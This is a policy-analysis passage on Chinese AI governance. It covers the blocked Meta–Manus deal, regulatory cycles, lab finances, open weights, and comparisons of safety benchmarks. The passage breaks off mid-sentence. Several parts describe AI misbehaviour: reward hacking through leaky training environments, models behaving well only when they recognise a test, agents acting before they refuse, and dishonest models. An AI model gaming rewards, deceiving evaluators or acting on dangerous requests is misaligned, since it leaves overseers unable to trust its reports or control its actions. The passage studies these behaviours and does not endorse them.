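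Chinese officials blocked Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus in a one-sentence statement that gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The best guess is that they did not want an American company to own the technology and employ the team. Officials reportedly restricted Manus executives from leaving the country during the review, according to The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026). A Chinese disputes lawyer writing for Chambers notes that the law allows no appeal, and infers that such a bare order usually follows failed negotiations.

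The owners had a lot to lose, since press estimates put the price at US$2 billion to US$2.5 billion, at least four times Manus's reported valuation eight months earlier. Meta insisted that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026), but it gave way and had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June 12, about six weeks after the order (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). Beijing blocks Facebook, but Chinese advertisers supplied about 11% of Meta's revenue in 2024, which may help explain why the company didn't fight.

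Carrying out the order to separate Manus from Meta was messy, and it could not undo what Meta's engineers had learned since the acquisition. Early investors planned to buy Manus back for US$2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August, Manus told users that it was independent again and would delete some of the data they had created since the acquisition, though they could back it up and restore it two days later, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026).

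So far, the reversal has lasted. In October, Manus's parent raised more than US$500 million from Boyu Capital, IDG Capital, Tencent and others, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). It had reportedly sought a valuation of US$4 billion, twice Meta's price (China Money Network, *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition*, 2026). It is also reopening its Beijing office, according to Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026).

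Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, says China's decision to block Meta's purchase of Manus was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in Chinese AI under the 2021 review rules. Other founders can infer from the decision that moving abroad offers little protection. The law firm O'Melveny notes that officials referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, which let them disregard the Singapore registration. Another law firm, Withers, describes pressure from the securities regulator on companies to list directly in Hong Kong rather than through offshore holding companies. The published decision does not mention what an autonomous agent might do to its users or anyone else.

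### The model in *High Wire*

Angela Zhang's book *High Wire* (2024) offers a general explanation for such episodes, which she calls the dynamic pyramid model. The first of its three parts is hierarchy, with China's leaders at the top and regulators, companies and the public below them. Regulators answer to the leaders, so they do little while the leaders favour an industry or send unclear signals. Once the leaders clearly want action, regulators do too much, partly to show loyalty.

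This leads to the second part, volatility, in which long periods of neglect give way to sudden crackdowns. The third part is fragility. Harsh measures scare investors and damage the economy, but subordinates are slow to report bad news, so leaders learn about the damage late and then reverse course abruptly. The model therefore predicts official tolerance, then sudden action, then easing.

| Episode | Tolerance beforehand? | Sudden action? | Later easing? |
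|---|---|---|---|
| Neihan Duanzi | Partly, amid earlier criticism of ByteDance's content | Yes | No, the app stayed closed |
| Minors' gaming | No, restrictions date back to the early 2000s | Partly, after earlier limits | Not for minors |
| Ant | Yes | Yes, two days before trading | Partly, after a long restructuring |
| Alibaba | Yes, despite the 2019 warning | Yes | Yes |
| Didi | Partly, with a reported private warning | Yes, two days after listing | Yes, the app returned |
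| Manus | Yes, the move to Singapore went ahead | Partly, after a review of over three months | Too early to tell |

The model fits Ant, Alibaba and Didi well, but Angela Zhang developed it largely to explain the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, so the other three cases are a better test. Their results are mixed. Officials tightened the gaming limits over many years and have not relaxed them for minors. The Manus order came while the leadership was courting AI companies, when the model predicts little intervention. The model could still fit the order if officials were never lenient about foreign ownership of AI, but it would then need a separate cycle for each subject, which would make it much harder to refute.

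The model mainly describes regulators, but it also implies that firms in such a system would watch the leaders' mood more closely than the text of the rules, and respond to a change with fast, conspicuous gestures. Zhang Yiming's overnight apology and Alibaba's 100 billion yuan pledge fit this well.

The Manus order concerned ownership, not the harms of AI, so it does not really contradict Angela Zhang's forecast that AI regulation will stay lax until a serious accident. But it shows that a state can be strict about control while being lax about safety.

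### The relaxation after 2022

Officials began to signal an end to the crackdown in early 2022. They resumed game approvals that April, after a freeze of about eight months, and the fines for Didi and Ant closed two of the biggest cases. By then Alibaba and Tencent had lost 60% to 75% of their market value. Angela Zhang thinks the crackdown probably widened the gap between Chinese and American technology companies. The crackdown also pushed Chinese firms to look for customers abroad.

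In December 2023 the games regulator published draft limits on spending in games. Tencent's shares fell by about 12% in a day, and NetEase's by about 25%. The draft disappeared from the regulator's website the following month. Officials had accepted much larger losses in 2021, so this quick retreat is good evidence that investors' reactions mattered more to them than before.

On February 17, 2025, Xi Jinping held his first symposium with private entrepreneurs since 2018. Jack Ma sat in the front row, and Tencent's Pony Ma and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng also attended. Xi told them that private businesses had broad prospects and promised to remove barriers. Baidu's Robin Li did not appear to be there, and Baidu's shares fell by about 7% in Hong Kong that day, which suggests that investors still considered political favour valuable.

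The Private Economy Promotion Law followed, taking effect on May 20, 2025. It promises private firms equal access to markets, prohibits officials from imposing illegal fines, and affirms the Party's leadership. The law gives companies some arguments against greedy local officials, but it would have been little use to Manus, because security-review decisions are final. The state also kept the golden shares it had acquired in technology subsidiaries. During the relaxation, officials used their power over companies less often but kept most of it.

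### What carries over to AI safety

These episodes are strong evidence that a Chinese technology company will give up a great deal of money when the state makes a firm demand. Ant and Didi lost far more than would have made commercial sense without the threat of punishment. The gaming case is weaker evidence because minors brought Tencent so little business. None of the six cases involved a demand to test a product for catastrophic risks, so their implications for frontier AI depend on how closely such a demand would resemble the earlier ones.

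The demands that worked were specific, their results were easy to see, and refusal threatened the business. The gaming rule set an exact hour, and anyone could check whether Neihan Duanzi was online, whether Didi was in the app stores or who owned Manus. A demand to "test for loss of control" would currently meet none of these conditions. Experts disagree about what counts as passing, a regulator cannot tell from a finished chatbot whether the developer ran the tests, and no permit is known to depend on them. TC260's framework is voluntary, which makes it more like the 2019 warning that Alibaba ignored than the fine that made it comply.

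Regulators could change some of this fairly easily for biological and cyber misuse. They could require developers to file test records, rerun a sample of the tests on the same model, and refuse permission if the results did not match. They already check models' answers to political questions in roughly this way. Monitoring a few dozen leading AI developers would also be much easier than monitoring tens of thousands of game studios.

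The gaming studies also suggest how developers might get around such a requirement. Zhou and colleagues found that 59% of the heavy gamers they surveyed turned to short videos when they could not play, which obeyed the rule but kept them on a screen. A developer that had to test its public chatbot could similarly keep its most capable model for internal use, where the filing rules do not apply. Moving abroad to avoid the tests would be riskier after Manus, but only if officials cared about the tests as much as they cared about who owned Manus.

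Beijing is less likely to threaten a company like DeepSeek over safety because such a company matters to the competition with America and officials now know the damage a crackdown can do. Ant was also a national champion, but regulators still stopped its listing because, on Angela Zhang's reading, they feared a financial crisis. They understood that danger and could find evidence of it in Ant's accounts. Even a willing regulator would have trouble finding comparable evidence that humans could lose control of an AI system, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

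## What do investors, customers and rivals reward?

Chinese officials have set no enforceable requirement that developers test for frontier risks, so commercial incentives should matter most for that testing. The AI start-ups spend far more than they earn and rely on investors to cover the difference. Those investors have mainly rewarded better models and faster growth. Customers pay for some kinds of safety, mostly those that protect the customers themselves.

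### Prices, losses and shares

Chinese developers have competed hard on price since May 2024, when DeepSeek released a cheap model called V2 and ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu cut their own prices within weeks. Zhipu was still selling slightly below cost in the first half of 2025, when the gross margin on its API, the paid service through which other companies' software uses its models, was −0.4%, according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). A year later the margin was 24.6%.

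Prices for the best models have since risen. The *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* from Zhipu, which is listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology, describes a market moving away from a "blind price war". Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription by 30% in February 2026 and its API prices by 83% in a few months, and still could not meet demand because it was short of computing power. But its coding plan cost only a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans in June, so a low price remains a large part of its appeal.

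Zhipu and MiniMax both grew very fast in the first half of 2026, but neither came close to making a profit. The revenue and margins below come from Knowledge Atlas Technology's and MiniMax's announcements, both titled *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The losses come from Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) and Caixin Global's *MiniMax's Revenue Jumps 280% as Business Customers Drive Growth* (2026).

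| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 954 million yuan | US$117 million |
| Growth over a year | 400% | 283% |
| Gross margin (a year earlier) | 26% (50%) | 18% (12%) |
| Loss | 2.07 billion yuan | About US$358 million |
| Loss per unit of revenue | 2.2 | 3.1 |

Zhipu's loss was 12% smaller than a year earlier, but Huxiu points out that, excluding share-based pay and changes in the book value of financial instruments, it grew from 1.75 billion to 1.96 billion yuan. Research and development alone cost 2.2 times the company's revenue.

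A company with such losses has to keep raising money. Zhipu raised HK$4.17 billion when it listed in January and set aside 70% of it for model research (Caixin Global, *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut*, 2026). Five months later it was planning a second listing in Shanghai to raise another 15 billion yuan (Caixin Global, *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion*, 2026), and the large share placement in Hong Kong followed in July. The Reuters Breakingviews columnist Robyn Mak writes that such unprofitable companies list because American investors had pulled back from Chinese start-ups and government money was going to "hard tech" such as semiconductors.

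Investors have rewarded Zhipu heavily for its launches. On a Monday in June 2026, two days after the company announced its GLM-5.2 model, its shares rose by 32.8% to HK$1,457. *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model* (Chang) puts the rise since January's listing at nearly 820%. That figure seems to leave out most of Monday's jump, because HK$1,457 is about 12.5 times the offer price of HK$116.20, a rise of more than 1,150%. With roughly 440 million shares, the company gained about HK$160 billion in value that Monday. The shares also rose because Washington had just ordered the suspension of top American models overseas, and investors expected some users of those models to switch to Zhipu.

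Zhipu's shares peaked at HK$2,980 on June 22 and had fallen by 60% by the end of August, but were still at ten times the offer price. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that scores on public benchmarks, the standard tests used to rank models, have a very direct effect on Zhipu's share price. Zhipu's managers therefore have good reason to work on raising those scores, and testing a model for biological misuse doesn't raise them.

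DeepSeek has been less exposed to this pressure. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan in its first outside funding round, Tencent about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). The company originally wanted another 50 billion yuan from its second round. Demand jumped after it released its latest model, and reports on October 6 put the round at 80 billion yuan or more, about US$12 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* later gave a total of nearly US$16 billion. DeepSeek has also hired a bank to prepare for a possible listing in Shanghai. If it lists, we can see whether its conduct becomes more like Zhipu's.

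### Why would a start-up give its model away?

A company that loses money has more reason to publish its model's weights if it has too few chips to serve everyone, even though anyone can then run the model without paying. Export controls have put most Chinese start-ups in that position. Zhipu's access to American technology has also been limited by its place on the US government's Entity List since January 2025, according to eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO*.

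Suppose that 40 million people want a start-up's model and it has chips for 10 million. If it keeps the weights closed, it serves 10 million and turns away 30 million. If it publishes them and half the users go to other hosts, 20 million people still want the start-up's own service, which is twice as many as it can handle. It has lost no business, and another 20 million people are using its model. Write D for the number who want the model, s for the share who leave for other hosts and K for the number the developer can serve. Publishing then costs it no customers as long as

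D × (1 − s) ≥ K

A cloud company with chips for 100 million would lose 20 million of its 40 million users by doing the same thing.

The calculation leaves out prices. Other hosts can undercut the developer, so publishing a model may reduce what the developer earns per user even if its servers stay full. Zhipu's price rises suggest that the chip shortage has so far mattered more than competition from other hosts. If chips became plentiful, K would rise and a start-up would have more reason not to publish its best model.

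The start-up also gains when people it could never have served use its open models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes how open releases give researchers credibility among their peers, which presumably helps with hiring, and how developers hope to steer users of the free model towards paid products. Adoption figures also help with fundraising. Zhipu told prospective investors that developers had downloaded its open models more than 45 million times. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires very large commercial users to credit the model, which gives the company free advertising.

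Companies with their own clouds have less to gain from publishing their models' weights, and Baidu's chief executive was for years one of China's strongest advocates of closed models. Baidu published its ERNIE 4.5 weights in June 2025, after free rival models had spread. Alibaba had found another way to profit, by giving away Qwen and renting out the computers that run it. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its own model, and Meinhardt and colleagues think such choices may bring business to Alibaba's cloud. A cloud owner can therefore profit by publishing some models to attract customers and keeping its strongest one closed.

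Developers that release open weights save the cost of monitoring for misuse on computers they don't run. This is bad for safety because usually nobody else does the monitoring. When MiniMax told prospective investors about the risks of publishing models, it described use by competitors and disputes over open-source licences, but did not mention that users might remove the safeguards.

### What MiniMax warned investors about

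Companies listing in Hong Kong must disclose their material risks, and their lawyers tend to include almost anything a shareholder might sue over. MiniMax warned that advanced AI could develop unexpected capabilities such as "strategic planning or deception", and that competitive pressure could worsen the dangers. It also mentioned phishing, deepfakes, self-harm and emotional dependence among minors. These warnings show that the company knew of the risks, but they are weak evidence that it spent anything on reducing them.

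Risks tied to a figure or an incident are more informative. In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax in California over film characters that its video generator, Hailuo, had reproduced. The studios listed about 500 copyright registrations and claimed up to US$150,000 for each work, or about US$75 million in total. That is nearly as much as MiniMax's 2025 revenue and about 50 times the maximum fine under China's Cybersecurity Law. The lawsuit gave MiniMax a much larger financial reason to block the studios' characters than the fine gave it to obey the CAC, although the CAC can also take a service offline.

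Apple's App Store had a similar effect. In December 2024 a version of MiniMax's character-chat app, Talkie, disappeared from the store in some countries for about two months, and average daily downloads fell by around 16,800. MiniMax said that it received no reason from Apple and knew of no illegality or product defect. The company still changed Talkie's features during those two months to improve what it called risk management, and the updated app then returned. No Chinese official appears in this account. It is fairly good evidence that a private gatekeeper can change a Chinese developer's safeguards, but because Apple's reason is unknown, it is unclear which harm the changes addressed.

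### Which kinds of safety pay?

Business customers pay for reliability. Institutions accounted for 4.7 billion of the 5.3 billion yuan that Chinese customers spent on large language models in 2024, according to an estimate Zhipu gave investors. A company that uses a model for financial analysis can lose money if the model invents a figure, and Zhipu advertised that GLM-4.5 had the second-lowest hallucination rate on one leaderboard. MiniMax told investors that customers increasingly wanted better privacy, security and data governance.

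In all these cases, the person harmed by a failure can stop paying, sue or remove the product from a shop. Someone infected with an engineered pathogen probably never bought anything from the developer whose model helped make it. The developer would suffer if investigators traced the attack to its model, but open weights make that hard, and its reputational damage would be tiny compared with the harm from the attack. Buyers abroad could change this by refusing models that haven't been tested for dangerous capabilities, but so far they seem to choose Chinese models mainly for other reasons. The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* attributes MiniMax's growth to demand for cheaper alternatives to American systems.

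Refusals can also drive users away, especially when they block legitimate work. Weeks after Zhipu released GLM-5.2, AI researchers told Interconnects that they were still using it, partly because it was fast and partly because it had "no rollbacks" when they worked on frontier AI. They apparently meant that it did not restrict such work the way American models did, in which case a weaker safeguard was part of the model's appeal.

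Delaying a release is probably the most expensive safety measure. Zhipu's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) grew from US$1 billion in early July 2026 to US$1.6 billion at the end of August. At that pace, a company that held back a better model for two months could lose a great deal of revenue, and it might also miss an opening like the one in June. Safety testing also uses chips that could otherwise serve paying customers.

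### Five to ten people

Safety staffing is another sign of what companies think is worth paying for. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that each of the main Chinese developers has only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. They also write that project leads want senior researchers to work on capabilities, and that people in the industry widely regard slowing the development cycle as too costly.

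CMLKevin and Sun run an AI safety community in China whose courses laboratory employees often take. They base their account of priorities on conversations with employees, but they don't explain how they reached their estimate or which jobs they counted. They also want donations and investment for a team that would work inside these companies, so they benefit if the shortage looks severe. Their contacts make the estimate useful as a rough guide, but it isn't precise enough to support conclusions that depend on whether the number is, say, ten or 25.

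Even 25 would be very few compared with the teams that censor content. In 2018 ByteDance promised to employ 10,000 content reviewers, about a thousand times the upper end of CMLKevin and Sun's range. The comparison is crude because those reviewers were for social media posts, not a language model. Either state control or commercial incentives could explain the gap, since officials had demanded content review but not alignment research, and customers weren't paying for alignment research either. Small alignment teams are therefore weak evidence about whether the state or the market matters more.

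CMLKevin and Sun want to fix reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a flaw in how its work is checked instead of doing the task. This can happen when developers train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when an automatic check finds that it succeeded. CMLKevin and Sun report that two-thirds of the training environments that Xiaomi published with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through the logs of Git, the software that records changes to code. A model could use such leaks to earn rewards without doing the tasks properly.

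Fixing these environments should be profitable, since a coding model that cheats is a worse product. Several laboratories have shown interest in the work, but according to CMLKevin and Sun, they still assign too few people to it. If that is right, the pressure to release quickly can crowd out even safety work that would benefit customers, and work that benefits only non-customers would probably be neglected even more.

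### Do American developers behave differently?

American developers also lose researchers to rivals, chase benchmark scores and spend enormous sums on chips, yet Interconnects suggests that the leading American firms test their models for longer than their Chinese counterparts. It estimates that Zhipu probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and that Chinese laboratories use the extra time to improve their scores. Not all of the American delay is safety testing, and the estimate comes from an outside observer, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation beyond competition.

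One obvious explanation is market position. OpenAI and Anthropic have had so much demand for their existing models that they could wait to release new ones. Zhipu has to win customers from them, and a new model is its best way to do that. According to Interconnects, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is much closer to the Chinese laboratories in this respect, yet it is an American company with no party secretary or CAC filing. That supports the commercial explanation, although it is only one company. If the explanation is right, a Chinese developer that gained a secure lead should test its models for longer, even without a new rule from Beijing.

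Each quick Chinese release reduces what an American company can earn by waiting, so American companies might shorten their testing periods. Interconnects expects this race to continue because so many labs are now close to the frontier.

### When the state creates the market

Government policy creates some of these commercial incentives. Several Chinese cities give start-ups vouchers that pay part of their computing bills, and some local governments now offer money specifically to projects that work with open-source communities. Meinhardt and colleagues find that national support for open models has mostly meant a favourable environment rather than direct subsidies, and that DeepSeek achieved its early success with little or no state help. That had changed by October 2026. If state investors supplied 27% of a round of nearly US$16 billion, they put in about US$4.3 billion, so Mak's point about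 government money going elsewhere no longer holds for DeepSeek.

A subsidy without safety conditions makes it cheaper for a developer to do what it already wanted. A start-up could use free computing time to test for cyber misuse or to train its next model sooner, and its investors would probably prefer the second. Subsidies for open-source work may even increase frontier risks, because they reward publication whether or not anyone has tested the model.

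Public procurement is harder to classify. By March 2025 at least 72 local government agencies had built versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems. DeepSeek reportedly installed models on some public clients' own computers to meet their security and compliance needs. A private bank might ask for the same thing, so this could be ordinary customer service. The contract terms, which would show whether the agencies also demanded political filters, are not public.

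Zhipu's change in customers helps separate the effect of state purchasing from that of regulation. In the first half of 2025, 84.8% of its revenue came from models installed on customers' own machines. Telecom operators and public bodies accounted for 43% of that revenue, or roughly a third of Zhipu's total. By the first half of 2026, installed models brought in only 13.5% of revenue, and the API brought in the other 86.5%. If the mix of customers for installed models stayed the same, state-linked buyers of these models now supply only about 6% of Zhipu's revenue, though some public bodies may also pay for the API. The rules Zhipu faces in China changed much less over that year than its customers did. If state purchasing had shaped its safeguards, they should have started to change in 2026, most visibly in the products it sells to programmers abroad.

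## Do the models' safeguards follow the state's demands?

China's rules require checks on a chatbot's political answers, but not on its help with cyberattacks or weapons. If state demands explain what Chinese models refuse, they should respond similarly to political questions but differ widely on dangerous requests. They should also answer political questions more freely where Chinese officials have little interest, such as in Spanish-language conversations.

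Most measurements of the models' safeguards come from outside the companies that develop them. The nine developers had published safety results for only 31 of 857 releases by mid-September 2026, according to a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

### How closely do the models follow the Party's line?

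In November 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked Moonshot's newly released Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, scored about the same in Chinese.

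Kimi's score of 26% doesn't show that the other 74% of its answers were frank, because an answer can omit a talking point and still dodge the question. The score also isn't a refusal rate, so subtracting it from the misuse figures below wouldn't measure the gap between political and other safeguards.

The evaluation also covered Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek's original R1. Both must have scored lower than R1-0528, although their developers worked under the same content rules. DeepSeek's score rose between January and May 2025. During those months the company became famous, Liang Wenfeng attended Xi's symposium, and the test that chatbots are expected to pass became a national standard. This fits the state-control explanation, but two models are weak evidence of a trend, and DeepSeek may have changed its training data for other reasons.

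The 19-point difference between Kimi's Chinese and English answers looks like strong evidence of state control. Some of it probably comes from the training data, however. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite studies in which Western models also censored themselves when users wrote in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the available text. A fairer estimate subtracts the difference in a model whose developer doesn't answer to Beijing:

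effect of the developer's choices = (Kimi in Chinese − Kimi in English) − (GPT-5 in Chinese − GPT-5 in English)

If GPT-5's scores differed by a hypothetical 4 points, subtracting those from Kimi's 19-point difference would leave 15. State demands would account for at most those 15 points, because Moonshot and OpenAI presumably trained on different Chinese texts, which could also explain part of the difference.

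Developers have a strong reason to train their models for Chinese political questions. About half of the prompts the CAC wants models to refuse concern ideology and criticism of the Party, according to Ball and Hackemann. Kimi's low scores in other languages suggest that Moonshot did little more than its Chinese service needed. A company that wanted to spread the Party's views abroad would probably have included Spanish and Arabic. State demands seem to explain why Moonshot added the political training, and the wish to keep foreign users may explain why it did not extend that training further.

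### What happens when users ask for something dangerous?

Several organisations have tested the same model families on requests for help with crime or violence. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports how well models from 2025 resisted adversarial prompts in tests by Holistic AI, which sells AI governance tools. Ubicloud, a cloud company, averaged scores from five safety benchmarks. 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026) describes the results of the most realistic test, which comes from Arena, a platform that ranks models by users' votes.

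| Tester | What the number means | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic AI | Adversarial prompts resisted (higher is safer) | MiniMax M2 100%, DeepSeek 87%, Qwen3-VL 84%, Kimi K2 42%, QwQ-32B 32% | Claude 100%, GPT-4.5 97% |
| Ubicloud | Average safety score (higher is safer) | DeepSeek V4 Pro 78.90 | Nemotron 3 Ultra 93.55 |
| Arena | Runs that carried out a dangerous request (lower is safer) | Kimi K3.1 Pro 8.4%, MiniMax M3.1 Flash 44.2% | Inkling 2 Small 3.6% |

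From 180,000 real conversations, Arena picked 735 dangerous requests involving cyberattacks, fraud and breaches of privacy. Fifteen open-weight models received each request five times, running as agents with tools in an offline test environment. Other models judged that the fifteen had helped in about 15% of runs on average.

When each request was run five times, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied at least once with 68.3% of the requests. If every run had carried the same 44.2% chance of compliance, that share would have been 1 − 0.558^5, or about 95%. The model must have refused some requests almost every time while routinely carrying out others. MiniMax seems to have trained real safeguards into the model, but they cover only some of Arena's requests.

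Arena also found that in 29.5% of cases a model began to act before refusing. China's national standard judges a chatbot by its answers, so a tester who followed it could count such a case as a success. This matters little for political content, where the harm comes from the answer itself, but a great deal for an agent that can send email or run code.

### Same rules, different companies

MiniMax and Moonshot ranked in opposite order in these tests. In Holistic AI's test, MiniMax M2 resisted every adversarial prompt, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 resisted fewer than half. In Arena's test, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash carried out dangerous requests about five times as often as Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. The comparison is rough because the tests differ and, judging by their names, the two models in Arena's test belong to different tiers of their makers' ranges. But size alone can't explain Arena's result, since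 the safest model in that test was Inkling 2 Small.

Neither explanation predicts the swap, because both companies faced the same Chinese rules throughout and MiniMax was already earning most of its revenue abroad when it released M2. The American cloud companies that may host Kimi might well ask for stronger safeguards, which would give Moonshot a commercial reason to improve, but nobody has shown that they asked.

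Differences within one company can be just as large. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL resisted 84% of Holistic AI's adversarial prompts, while its QwQ-32B resisted only 32%, although the two models share an owner, a regulator and a party organisation. The most likely reason is that Qwen3-VL got more safety training. A single model is therefore an unreliable guide to a company's attitude to safety.

XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* describes ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 as "particularly brittle" under adversarial pressure, even though the company has employed thousands of content reviewers. On one test with images, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both fell to a safety rate of about 60%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 97% across the adversarial tests.

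American companies also differ from each other. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates how likely one attempt is to get past a model's safeguards against chemical misuse, using test questions kept private so that developers can't train on them. The estimate was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Since two American firms can differ fourfold, a difference between Chinese firms doesn't necessarily reflect their politics.

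### Does the contrast support the state-control explanation?

On politics, the evidence supports the state-control explanation fairly strongly. Without permits and penalties, a company that wanted customers might avoid offending Chinese readers, but it would have less reason to train a model to repeat official positions. A large difference between a model's Chinese and English answers is likely under the state-control explanation and less likely under the commercial one, even after allowing for the training data. The variation between Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi weakens the evidence a little, because it shows that companies have some latitude even on politics.

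The models' uneven handling of dangerous requests is less useful for telling whether state control or commercial incentives shape their safeguards, because either would likely produce it. A better test is to find harms that officials treat differently and check whether the safeguards differ in the same way.

Fraud is one such case, because Chinese enforcement concentrates on deception rather than cyber misuse. If safeguards followed enforcement, models would refuse fraud more reliably than cyberattacks. In Arena's test, they complied in 18.9% of fraud runs and 11.6% of cyberattack runs. Those averages include American models, and a fraudulent letter is harder to recognise than an attack on a server because it looks more like ordinary writing. The result is still some evidence against the idea that developers concentrate on what officials punish, though developers may feel little pressure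 from enforcement because most penalties fall on users.

### Misuse improved, loss of control did not

The first report from Concordia AI's frontier risk monitor, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 leading developers worldwide. Only 40% of the models scored above 80 for the strength of their safeguards, and 20% scored below 60, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 on every test, so the models that fell short were not all Chinese.

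Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that, by the first quarter of the year, safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. TC260's framework had named both dangers in September 2025. If developers had simply been following the framework, we would expect progress on both.

The commercial explanation accounts for the split more easily. A journalist or corporate customer can quickly test whether a model writes scam letters, and a bad result embarrasses the developer. Hardly any buyers check whether a model would mislead its developers. But the difference in difficulty probably matters at least as much. Developers know how to train a model to refuse recognisably harmful requests, but making it honest is harder. On MASK, a benchmark for honesty, only four models in the 2025 report scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. Concordia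 AI treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control because a dishonest model may misrepresent what it can do or has done.

Misuse safeguards also improved before any Chinese rule required it, which a strict version of the state-control explanation does not easily explain. Companies may have been preparing for rules they expected, but if that were the main reason, the improvement should be larger in China than elsewhere.

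In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The indices could have risen without safeguards deteriorating again, because a more capable model does more damage when its safeguards fail. Concordia AI had also launched a new version of the monitor in July, and a change of method could account for part of the increase.

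State bodies have also started to measure these risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), published for the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, assesses a broad range of frontier risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, invites companies to register for annual safety tests. It runs the tests in June and July, issues certificates and publicises the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

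In the 2025 round of its test for models that write code, CAICT, a state body, reportedly found that most lacked safeguards against cyber misuse, and it identified this weakness publicly. This is roughly what one would expect if developers had built their safeguards around the filing, which doesn't test for cyber misuse. The certificates may help in future. No permit is known to depend on one, but a company could show it to a bank or ministry that is choosing a supplier, so the state is creating a commercial incentive instead of giving an order.

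DeepSeek has gone further than either the rules or CAICT's voluntary tests demand. It commissioned an outside evaluation of its V4 Pro model, which appeared in November 2026 as Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*. Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests. DeepSeek had no veto over the findings, and the fee did not depend on them. The European Union's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk" for dangers from the most capable models, so the assessment may have been intended for European regulators rather than Chinese ones.

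### American models with open weights

Most of the Chinese models in these tests have open weights, while Claude, Gemini and GPT are closed, so openness could explain what looks like a difference between countries. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, December 2026) reported that open-weight models fared worst in a comparison of how leading models behave as agents.

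American open-weight models help to separate the two effects because they show that a developer can publish its weights and still train a model to refuse well. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate of harmful compliance in Arena's test. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by almost 15 points in Ubicloud's average of five benchmarks. Most of that lead came from three benchmarks, and the largest gap was 99.41 against 59.02. On another benchmark, the two models were practically level.

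It can also do so in China. Kimi nearly tied with Claude in Ubicloud's average, and K3.1 Pro came second among 15 models in Arena's test. Two strong American models and one strong Chinese family are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that DeepSeek and MiniMax could have done better under the rules they had.

The averages may overstate how strong the better models' safeguards are. Three of the four models that Ubicloud compared refused 96% to 99% of the harmful requests on a well-known benchmark. When nearly all models score that high, the benchmark no longer distinguishes a strong safeguard from one that works only on familiar questions.

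*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced a Safety Index on December 1, 2026 that avoids some of these problems. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the first. A model therefore can't get the top score by refusing everything. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as weapons, child abuse and attacks on computer systems, and deliberately leaves out ideological preferences. This makes it a fairly clean measure of the safeguards that Chinese political rules don't cover.

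Even this index tests open and closed models differently. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters the developers have added, and runs open models on its own computers without filters. That is the right way to find out what a determined person could do with each model, but it is a less fair measure of developers' conduct, because DeepSeek or Moonshot may have a filter on its own app that the test doesn't cover.

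### A refusal rate is not a measure of harm

A model that agrees to help with a cyberattack may still be useless for it. Roughly:

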